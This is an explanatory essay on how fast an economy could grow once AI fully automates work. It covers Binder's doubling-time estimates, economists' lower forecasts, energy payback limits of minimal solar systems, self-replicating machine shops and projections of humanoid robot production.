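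The slowdown in GDP also depends on how strongly people prefer human services. Erdil and Besiroglu think it realistic that people would insist on human providers for 5 to 10% of today's tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. Under their formula, GDP could then grow by a factor of up to 2,000 to 20,000. Both inputs are guesses about people's tastes in a future economy, but the preference would have to be much stronger to stop GDP growing early on.

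Shulman doubts that people would still prefer human workers once good robots were available. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers a robot nanny that is available day and night, never loses patience and has learned from caring for millions of children. If incomes were roughly equal, parents who wanted a human nanny would have to work about an hour for every hour of care. Shulman thinks few would do so for a worse service. His argument is weaker if incomes are very unequal, since rich owners could hire many people cheaply. It also doesn't apply to services that people value because a human performs them. For example, computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human tournaments.

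### Which measure answers which question

Physical output is the right measure of how much an economy can build. Binder uses it because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much is produced, and because full automation would disrupt the prices needed to calculate GDP. At the maximum growth rate, the doubling time does not depend on prices, because every industry grows at the same rate.

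During the transition from today's economy, industries would grow at different rates, so no single date would mark the first doubling. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder suggests energy production as the best single indicator of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

GDP is a better guide to growth in the things people pay for, weighted by how much they spend on them. It could therefore grow slowly while an automated economy built weapons or power stations very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise say of their own forecast that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if human preferences held back GDP.

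Neither physical output nor GDP tracks well-being closely. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group, the economist Phil Trammell imagined a society that consumes only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles its GDP, but no number of horses would give its people the life of a middle-class American today. Much of past growth came from new kinds of goods, while Binder's calculation covers only increases in the quantity of existing goods.

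More machines may not provide more of an existing service. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which would not get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. Davidson replied that output could still grow a lot through producing more of the goods that already exist. If everyone consumed as much as the people who already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, world output would be about 100 times larger.

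Standard GDP statistics may also miss some of what AI produces. Coyle and Poquiz argue, in a paper summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, that these statistics leave out free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. The error has been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised US growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

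### Why economists' forecasts differ

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of capital and labour, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expected AI to perform only about 5% of tasks profitably within the decade, so his result implies a saving of about 13% on those tasks.

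Acemoglu argued that the true gain would probably be smaller still, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). He has hardly changed his view since. Lichtenberg reported in Fortune in June 2026 that Acemoglu expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% and a rise in GDP of 1 to 1.5% over ten years.

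Multiplying tasks by savings is a sound method for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level. That criticism is stronger now because by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's forecast, like the OECD's, is not about full automation.

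Jones and Tonetti model a future in which automation continues, and they still find slow growth. They estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines helped mainly because they took over more tasks. To make this estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

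If automation continues as it has in the past, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that the model allows very fast growth, though only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that innovation is spread evenly across all tasks, when companies would have a strong incentive to concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model also relies on more than 40 years of data and gives little weight to AI's progress in the past few years. Both points suggest that automation could finish sooner than Jones and Tonetti predict, though neither shows that it will.

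The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can learn every essential task. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti considered a small set of tasks that machines never learn to do. In their model, workers eventually receive all income, and growth falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. Restrepo considered the case where computers can do all essential work. His paper, like Manning and Aguirre's, was written for a 2025 project in which the US National Bureau of Economic Research asked economists to assume that transformative AI exists. He found that wages fall towards the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some jobs.

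Another paper in that collection, also by Benjamin Jones, argues that in research, even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new products. These delays are a problem for forecasts that rely on rapid invention, but Binder's forecast does not rely on it.

Most economists expect much slower growth even if AI advances quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put the chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks, at 14% on average. The median economist expected GDP in that scenario to grow by 3.5% a year, which would double it in 20 years. This scenario also stops short of full automation, but the survey shows that few economists expect the conditions for Binder's estimate any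 time soon.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A commenter who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair. Binder argues that countries would find it hard to hold back, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its rivals, but he does not give a probability.

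Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low. They warn against high confidence either way, because the forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. A participant in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate on the subject, has the same worry. Erdil and Besiroglu's odds are for GDP growth of at least 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years or less, and not for physical output doubling every year.

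## Faster production methods and the physical limits on energy

The one-year doubling time assumes that an automated economy would keep the production methods that American industry used in 2017. Binder calls this assumption conservative, because those methods suit human workers earning human wages. He estimates that with other methods, all of them in use now or in the past, the economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year and double in four to eight months. New technology could shorten the time further, by an amount that depends partly on how quickly power supplies can generate the energy it takes to build them.

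### Four changes in method

Binder starts from the economy of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with plants at emergency utilisation, the central cost estimate for robots and computing, and no consumption. He gives each industry its own construction lag, assuming builders match today's fastest projects and never wait for permits. That economy would grow at 0.68 a year and double in 12 months.

An automated economy could grow faster if companies stopped paying for things that only human staff need. A mining company, for example, buys its miners lunch, rents offices for its managers and runs a payroll department. Binder removes such costs, along with office buildings. He also takes 10% off the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings, which would no longer need driver's cabs, washrooms or car parks. These changes raise growth to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. He is more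 confident of this change than of the others, which seems right because it mostly means leaving things out. Some of the cuts still rest on guesses, such as the share of legal and accounting work that exists only because companies employ people.

AI might also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Much of the gap reflects prices, location and measurement error. Bloom and colleagues (2019), whom Binder cites, trace about a third of the variation to management, research, information technology and workers' education. AI might supply all of these. Binder therefore assumes gains of around 10%, far less than the two- to fourfold increase that Forethought expected from similar evidence.

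He also assumes that half of this gain comes from saving labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap. The other half would reduce every input by about 5%. If materials and wear use up 55% of output, the formula for a single good, g = (1 − A − D)/B, gives about 12% faster growth, before allowing for lags.

Another saving comes from equipment that costs less but wears out sooner. Suppose one machine costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and another that does the same work costs $60,000 and lasts five. If the owner could earn 5% a year on other investments, the durable machine costs about $6,400 a year and the short-lived one $13,600. At 70%, the durable machine costs $70,000 a year and the short-lived one $43,000. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in 30 years, so the durable machine's output would be negligible for most of its life.

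It is unclear how far engineers could take this. A foundation still has to carry the same load, and a power line the same current. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate a limit for each type of asset. At those limits, growth would rise from 0.68 to almost 0.85 a year, and about half of the gain would come from buildings and other structures. But no measurements support these estimates, and Binder is not sure that engineers could reach the limits.

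Cheap labour would also make it worth using more workers and less machinery. Binder estimates that the robots and computing needed to replace a worker would cost about 8% of the worker's present wage. A modern steel mill might need five workers, while an older design needs fifty workers but $15 million less machinery. At $70,000 a worker, the older mill spends an extra $3.2 million a year on wages. The modern mill's extra machinery costs only $1.5 million a year if interest and wear are each 5%, so the modern mill is cheaper today. In an automated economy, the older mill's extra labour would cost about $250,000 a year, while the modern mill's extra machinery would cost over $11 million because the same money could earn 70% a year elsewhere.

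When Binder lets industries adjust in this way, half of them cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, whereas here the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

Together, the four changes raise growth to 1.28 a year, or to 1.41 if equipment reaches Claude's limits. Construction delays reduce the gain. For example, with a six-month lag for all capital, doubling output per unit of capital from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth by only two-thirds, from 0.59 to 0.98 a year.

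### Methods from 1947

Binder calculates from old input–output tables that the maximum growth rate with free labour was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. The rate fell because manufacturers, such as steel mills, spent those seventy years replacing workers with machinery. Each worker produced more, but each unit of output needed more capital, and capital limits growth once labour is free.

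Binder treats 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands with their own industries. The 2017 island makes robots and computers for all of them, because industry in 1947 had no recipe for robots or modern computers. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to provide its own construction and business services. An industry can't combine the best features of different years, so a smelter that uses the 1972 recipe also has to use 1972 builders and law firms. A computer program finds the mix of recipes that lets the islands as a group grow fastest.

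Binder judged 97 of the 398 goods in the 2017 tables similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years. The program takes its methods for making heavy materials mostly from the oldest tables and its methods for making machinery mostly from the 1987 tables. The table compares the results with those from 2017 methods alone. All the rates allow for construction lags.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
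|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without costs for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, no costs for human staff | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Old recipes for all 97 goods, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

The last row may be too optimistic. For the least comparable goods, Binder had to use inflation-adjusted sales instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours. He assumed that plants in every year had as much spare capacity as in 2017, and he borrowed the 1947 mix of buildings and machines from 1963. American firms had also invested little during the Depression, so much of their plant was old in 1947. If the capital figures are values after depreciation, as in the 2017 calculation, they understate the cost of building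 such plants new. The lower half of Binder's range, from 1 to 1.5 a year, therefore has better support than the upper half.

The range also assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they consumed some of their income, as assumed earlier (a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10%), a maximum growth rate of 1.28 a year would fall to 0.79, and output would double in ten to eleven months.

The energy source matters more. These calculations assume the economy keeps using today's fuels, and switching to solar power would cut growth to 0.48 a year even if there were no costs for human staff. To double in well under a year without fossil fuels, an economy would need power equipment that takes far fewer resources to build.

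### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve measures this by how many times production has to double before the unit cost halves. In the estimates Forethought collected, the number is three for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals and two to ten for energy. Computer chips are an outlier, at a fifth of a doubling. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, and it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

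Forethought concludes that robots would probably double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. It reasons that if each robot takes half as many resources to make, the same resources produce twice as many robots. If the resources needed per robot halve with every n doublings in the number of robots, each doubling time is 2^(−1/n) times the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of one year.

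| Doublings needed to halve the cost | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 7th | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 6 days | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 years |
| No improvement | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |

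Even slow learning would save several years over ten doublings. But these curves describe the price of one product, while an economy has to reproduce all its capital. Forethought acknowledges that factories or infrastructure could improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth. If half of the economy's capital never got cheaper, a 12-month doubling time could not fall below six months, however cheap the other half became.

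Industries also accumulate experience at different speeds. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so reaching one million would double their cumulative output more than three times. Copper producers would have to mine another 800 million tonnes to double theirs once.

Past cost reductions are also an imperfect guide because many of them came from saving labour. Costs fell for decades while the maximum growth rate in Binder's historical tables also fell. Machines did improve, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that, on individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. But firms also used more machines to employ fewer people. In an automated economy, engineers would have a strong reason to save machinery instead, so the same effort might shorten the doubling time more than it did in the past.

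Learning curves can't show where improvement would end. Forethought extended its curves to the point where robots would use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough for about 10¹⁴ of them, or a billion times the number made so far. By then the doubling time would be a few days if halving the cost took five doublings of cumulative production, and a few hours if it took three. If it took only one, the doubling time would be less than a second, which is impossible because parts can't be shipped or castings cooled that fast.

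### A minimal solar power system

Energy sets a more definite limit. An economy's growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the energy payback time of its power source, which is the time the source takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, which limits growth to about 100% a year. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an article on the bottlenecks to growth, describes this limit as far above any predicted growth rate, but it is close to Binder's predictions for an automated economy.

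Binder therefore estimated how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering, without speculative technology such as machines that assemble products atom by atom. Most of the weight of today's solar panels helps them survive about 25 years outdoors. With Claude's help, Binder designed a whole power system to last only one year.

The panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out on the ground, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over crops. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Together they turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. After a further 20% loss from dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers

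200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre.

Making a square metre of the film takes about 4.1 megajoules. At 40 watts, that square metre generates the same amount of energy in 4,100,000 / 40 = 102,500 seconds, or a little over a day.

Delivering the power takes more energy than making the panels. The next table covers a system that sends electricity 1,000 km and stores some of it in batteries for the night. The batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing.

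| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 megajoules | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 megajoules | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 megajoules | 2.0 days |
| **Total** | **0.90 megajoules** | **10.4 days** |

The payback time falls to 4.3 days if the panels are next to the factories and rises to 28 days if the power has to travel 3,000 km.

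Producing materials more efficiently would help less than using lighter designs. Chemistry sets the minimum energy needed to turn ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium works already use only about twice that minimum. Their efficiency has barely improved in decades. If producers could reach the minimum for every material, the payback time at 1,000 km would be 3.4 days.

### From energy payback to doubling time

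An energy payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power supply to double every week, but this figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces aluminium that embodies about 62 terajoules a year, so it has to run for 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as was used to build it.

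In an economy that doubled every 13 days, the average smelting cell would be less than three weeks old, so building cells would take almost as much energy as running them.

Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes. For the 1,000 km system with batteries, the payback time including factories is 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. Growth is fastest when g equals 1 divided by this payback time:

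g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

The solution is g = 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build factories lengthens this to 16 days. These are the shortest doubling times that energy would permit for four versions of the system:

| System | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
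|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the factories, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to the factories, batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |

Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no one makes them on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours but would have to last a year.

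The factories are also hypothetical. Claude estimated each one's weight and construction time, which was two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for the hottest. Tesla took nearly eight months to build its Shanghai plant. If every factory takes six months to build, Binder's equation gives a doubling time of about 33 days, which rises to about 51 days if construction takes a year. Binder also repeated the calculation with as much capital as today's factories and their suppliers use, and got a doubling time of 32 days without delays. So energy limits might rule out doubling in two weeks, but the calculations still give a doubling time of a month or two under much less favourable assumptions about the factories.

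Growth that fast could not continue for long on Earth. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying the 18 terawatts the world now uses would take about 450,000 square kilometres of perovskite film. After eight or nine more doublings, which would take less than five months at 16 days each, the film would cover all the world's land. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite needs, would run short at around 100 terawatts, though seawater contains much more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

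According to the summary of Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours, waste heat would be the hardest physical limit to overcome. It is a bigger problem for nuclear power than for solar, because reactors add heat to the Earth's surface, while panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

### Chips and complex machines

Even with free energy, an economy with today's machinery would take about five and a half months to double, so a power supply that doubled in weeks would not be enough to make the whole economy double that fast. Machine tools, vehicles, robots and chips would also need redesigns as drastic as the solar panel's. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he is less sure about complex machinery, which has long supply chains and is much harder to analyse from basic physics.

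The time it takes to make chips is a serious obstacle to an economy doubling in weeks but a modest one to doubling in months. An advanced chip now spends about 90 days in production. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would be about 50 times larger by the time the chip was finished, so manufacturers would have to start making chips for an economy 50 times the size of the one supplying them. Binder assumes elsewhere that automation could cut production to 30 days, but the economy would still grow almost fourfold in that time. An economy that doubled every six months would grow only about 40% in 90 days.

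In a reply to a reader, Binder (posting as djbinder) doubted that chips would limit even the one-year estimate, because chipmaking needs only a small share of all capital, but he said he had not investigated in detail.

Complex machines might become much easier to produce if labour became cheap. MRI scanners often cost more than $1 million, and *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* attributes much of the price to specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers with a lot of skilled labour. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from asking an AI model to break down the price. Cheaper labour would also do little to speed up steps that take time for physical or chemical reasons, as many steps in chipmaking do.

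### Insects and miniature factories

Some arguments for very short doubling times rely on biology. Forethought notes that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and considers days or weeks a plausible lower limit on the doubling time for machines. A reader of Forethought's note suggested growing insect-like organisms, which double their mass every one to three days, and reassembling them into larger machines through a process like metamorphosis.

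The comparison with flies and rats leaves out their food supply. They eat material that other organisms have already made, and the orchard that feeds the flies doesn't double every few days. An industrial economy has to start from rock and ore. The fastest algae grow from simple nutrients and double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry it to a factory. Biology proves that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that anything able to make steel and computers could reproduce as fast.

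Smaller machines may also copy themselves faster because their parts travel shorter distances. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species with nine machines, some of which had only been proposed. Replication time rose with roughly the fourth root of mass, so something a thousand times heavier took between five and six times as long. Freitas and Merkle left open whether this biological pattern holds for machines. They expected that, without nanotechnology, machines a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves.

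The engineer Carl Feynman gives a much shorter time in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. He describes a robotic machine shop that weighs 50 kilograms and fits in a cubic metre. He estimates that a human machinist would need about a year to build the contents of a full-size machine shop. Tools at one-fifth scale would work five times as fast, and running them day and night would make the work another four times faster. Feynman then doubles the time because robots are clumsier than people, which gives 52 / 5 / 4 × 2 = 5.2 weeks. On Freitas and Merkle's trend line, a machine of this weight would take about a year and a half.

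Feynman concedes that electric motors and ovens do not shrink well. A bigger problem is that his machine shop gets steel castings, electronics and other parts from outside. Steel makes up 92% of the shop's materials by weight, but, as one commenter objected, the remaining parts take far more effort per kilogram to make. A steel mill also can't shrink to fit in a shed, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Five weeks is therefore an estimate of how fast a workshop could copy itself while a much larger economy supplied the parts hardest to make.

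## The first doublings, built with the existing economy's output

An automated economy would start in much the same position as Feynman's machine shop, with a far larger economy supplying whatever it could not yet make. More investment from that larger economy would bring the automated economy's first doubling of output forward by up to several years, but would not change its eventual growth rate.

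### Growth with outside investment

Binder uses a simple model of the start. Let K be the capital of the automated economy, which begins at zero, and let g be its growth rate when it reinvests everything. The human economy produces a constant output Y each year, and its investors put a share s of that output into automated factories. Capital then grows by

dK/dt = gK + sY.

The first term is what the automated economy builds for itself, and the second is what it receives from outside. Starting from zero, the solution is

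K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated economy produces as much as the human one. If it takes k units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, this happens when K = kY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s).

About 18% of US GDP is private investment, and about 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, including housing. Most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services, which an automated factory could not use, so Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit on s. He finds that output would double in about five years at that level, and in about twelve years at 0.1% of GDP, or some $30 billion a year in the United States. The table shows the formula's results with k set at 3, roughly the current US ratio of capital to yearly output.

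| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 a year | g = 0.6 a year | g = 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 8.8 years |

When g is 0.6, investing 130 times as much brings the doubling forward by only eight years. Investing ten times as much makes the automated economy ten times as large on any given date, but at that growth rate, the economy would reach the same size less than four years later with the original investment.

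Outside investment raises the growth rate at first. After one year, capital in the example is growing at 1.3 a year, because investors are still adding more than the automated economy builds for itself. Its own construction overtakes their investment after ln 2 / g, or 14 months, however much they invest. By the end of the fifth year, the growth rate has fallen to 0.63 a year. If the investors stopped investing after two years, the automated economy would eventually be 30% smaller than if they had continued, a delay of about seven months.

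The upper limit of 13% is probably too high. Much of that investment replaces buildings and machines that wear out, so the human economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. But setting k at 3 overstates the doubling time. An economy that grows at 0.6 a year must make at least 0.6 units of new capital a year from each unit it has, so it would match the human economy's output once K reached 1.7Y. With 13% invested, that would take 3.6 years instead of 4.5. A k of 3 is better for estimating when the automated economy would have as much capital as the human one does now.

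The formula also assumes that investment is interchangeable. But if investors stop paying for shopping centres, the firms that build them can't make lathes instead.

### A transition in 71 industries

To deal with this problem, Binder modelled the change industry by industry. He used the 71-industry version of the 2017 US tables because the calculation was too slow with 398 industries. In the model, a planner starts with today's factories and decides at every moment how much each industry should produce and how much new capacity it should get.

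Let x be the list of every industry's output and z the list of their capacities. With the matrices A (purchased inputs), B (capital requirements) and D (depreciation) from the earlier calculation, a plan has to satisfy two conditions:

x ≤ z and x − Ax − Dz − c ≥ B × dz/dt.

No industry can produce more than its plant allows. The output of each good must cover the materials used in production, the replacement of worn-out capital, the amount c set aside for consumers and net exports, and the construction of planned capacity. The planner can leave a plant idle but can't turn it back into steel and concrete. If c is zero, every plant runs at capacity and growth is steady, these constraints give the earlier equation for the von Neumann rate.

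According to the turnpike theorem, which economists proved in the decades after the Second World War, the best long-term plan for almost any final goal is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay close to it, and switch to the desired goods only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to join a motorway.

Binder holds consumption at its present level, so that nobody becomes poorer and all additional output is available for investment. He also fixes net exports, so existing trade continues but American industry has to make everything the expansion requires.

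Industries grow at very different speeds during the transition, so Binder tracks the output of utilities as a measure of the whole economy. These are the times he finds without construction lags:

| Case | Electricity doubles | Quadruples | Reaches 8 times | Doubling time at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilisation | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 1.2 years |
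| Labour at central cost, current utilisation | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Labour at central cost, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 1.0 year |

The first doubling takes two to three times as long as later ones because the United States makes so little of what an expanding economy needs, especially machinery. The machinery and metals industries are small enough to double within months. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow because power generation is already a large industry and new power stations take a lot of capital. By the third doubling, the mix of industries is close to ideal and growth is almost at its maximum.

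Running existing plants harder helps more during the first doublings than in steady growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, consumes 80 and invests 20. If its existing plants produce 10% more and consumption stays the same, investment rises by half, from 20 to 30.

### Lags, saving and scrap

Construction lags also matter more during the transition. The next table combines them with limits on saving, at emergency utilisation. In each cell, the first number is the time for electricity to double and the second is the time for it to quadruple, in years.

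| Highest share of GDP invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

A half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling because the expansion takes several rounds, and each has to wait for the one before. Machine builders must first equip new machine works, which then equip the factories that make turbines and transformers. Only then can builders complete many more power stations. Binder slightly overstates the delay by assuming that nothing is under construction at the start, so that no new capacity appears in the first six months.

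Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. In his article for general readers, he gives a single figure of about four years, with the second doubling taking another two. The range assumes an average lag of no more than half a year. That suits factories built in a year or less, but power stations often take two years or more, and electricity limits the pace. A one-year lag, which gives a first doubling in roughly six years, may be closer to what builders could manage at first. Binder's model also assumes today's fuels, and electricity would take longer to double if the new power stations were solar farms with batteries.

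With consumption frozen, the share of output reinvested passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. But capping investment at half of GDP delays the first doubling by only about two months, because machine builders and construction firms can't expand fast enough in the early years to absorb more investment. Even if people consumed 80% of GDP throughout, electricity would double in under six years if there were no lags.

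Consumption could not start rising immediately, however, because several industries already sell their entire surplus to consumers. Raising consumption of all goods would leave these industries nothing to expand with. Binder therefore has the economy build capacity for a year first. In one version where consumption then grows steadily, electricity doubles in 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

When Binder let the planner demolish capital that the new economy doesn't need and reuse some of the parts, this saved at most a few months, even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, mostly in industries that would be smaller at maximum growth, such as housing, shops and health care. But people are still using most of these buildings, so demolishing them would lower living standards. The rest would yield little of use, because a factory that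 makes machines needs few of the things in a block of flats.

Binder found that postponing purchases of durable consumer goods also made a negligible difference. But he puts these goods at less than 2% of consumption, and in the US national accounts they are roughly a tenth. Car plants in particular might be worth converting, as American firms converted theirs in the Second World War, so this option could help more than he found.

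All these times assume that full automation is ready on the first day and that the planner makes no mistakes. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated builders would be slower than later ones, which would lengthen the times. But an economy on the verge of full automation would probably have already moved towards machinery and electronics, which would shorten them. Binder leaves out both effects because he sees no reliable way to estimate them.

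### What people would do in the first years

The early transition would be a boom for many workers. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction crews, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would reopen to take advantage of the higher prices, and more people might work in factories than before, until there were enough robots to replace them.

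Forethought also expects a first stage in which AI directs human workers, before fully automated factories take over. It estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, which is faster than Binder's economy grows even with no shortage of labour. Forethought gets faster growth because it assumes, on weak evidence, that AI would get far more out of the same people and machines, while Binder keeps the methods of 2017. AI-directed labour could still be important in the first year or two, when hardly any robots exist.

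### How many robots manufacturers could make

In Binder's model at emergency utilisation, the United States has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Robot makers are far from that scale today. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), add more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the 2026 total would be about 54,000, more than three times the roughly 16,000 shipped in 2025.

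Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the same half-year, the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collects other estimates, ranging from 19,100 to more than 30,000. The highest covers only Chinese makers.

Few of these robots do industrial work. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while manufacturing and warehouses together took 18%, or about 4,000 machines. Their rapid growth shows how fast factories can raise output from a tiny base, but it is poor evidence of how fast useful robots are spreading.

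In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand takes off at the end of 2027 and that people still run the factories. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

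They find two main obstacles, the time it takes to build factories and the floor space they need. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American firms have refitted car plants in under a year. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 10 square kilometres of factory floor.

The other obstacle is precision gearboxes, which turn the fast spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million a year of one essential type, and a humanoid needs six, so the entire supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes. But gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise production ten- to thirtyfold by 2030.

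Binder cites Epoch AI's range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year to check his own numbers. Suppose production grows at a constant rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million three years later, then doubles in the fourth year. By the end of that year, the world would have made 12 to 22 million humanoids, so Binder's 20 million is near the top of the plausible range. At the rates that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the total would be only 4 to 7 million.

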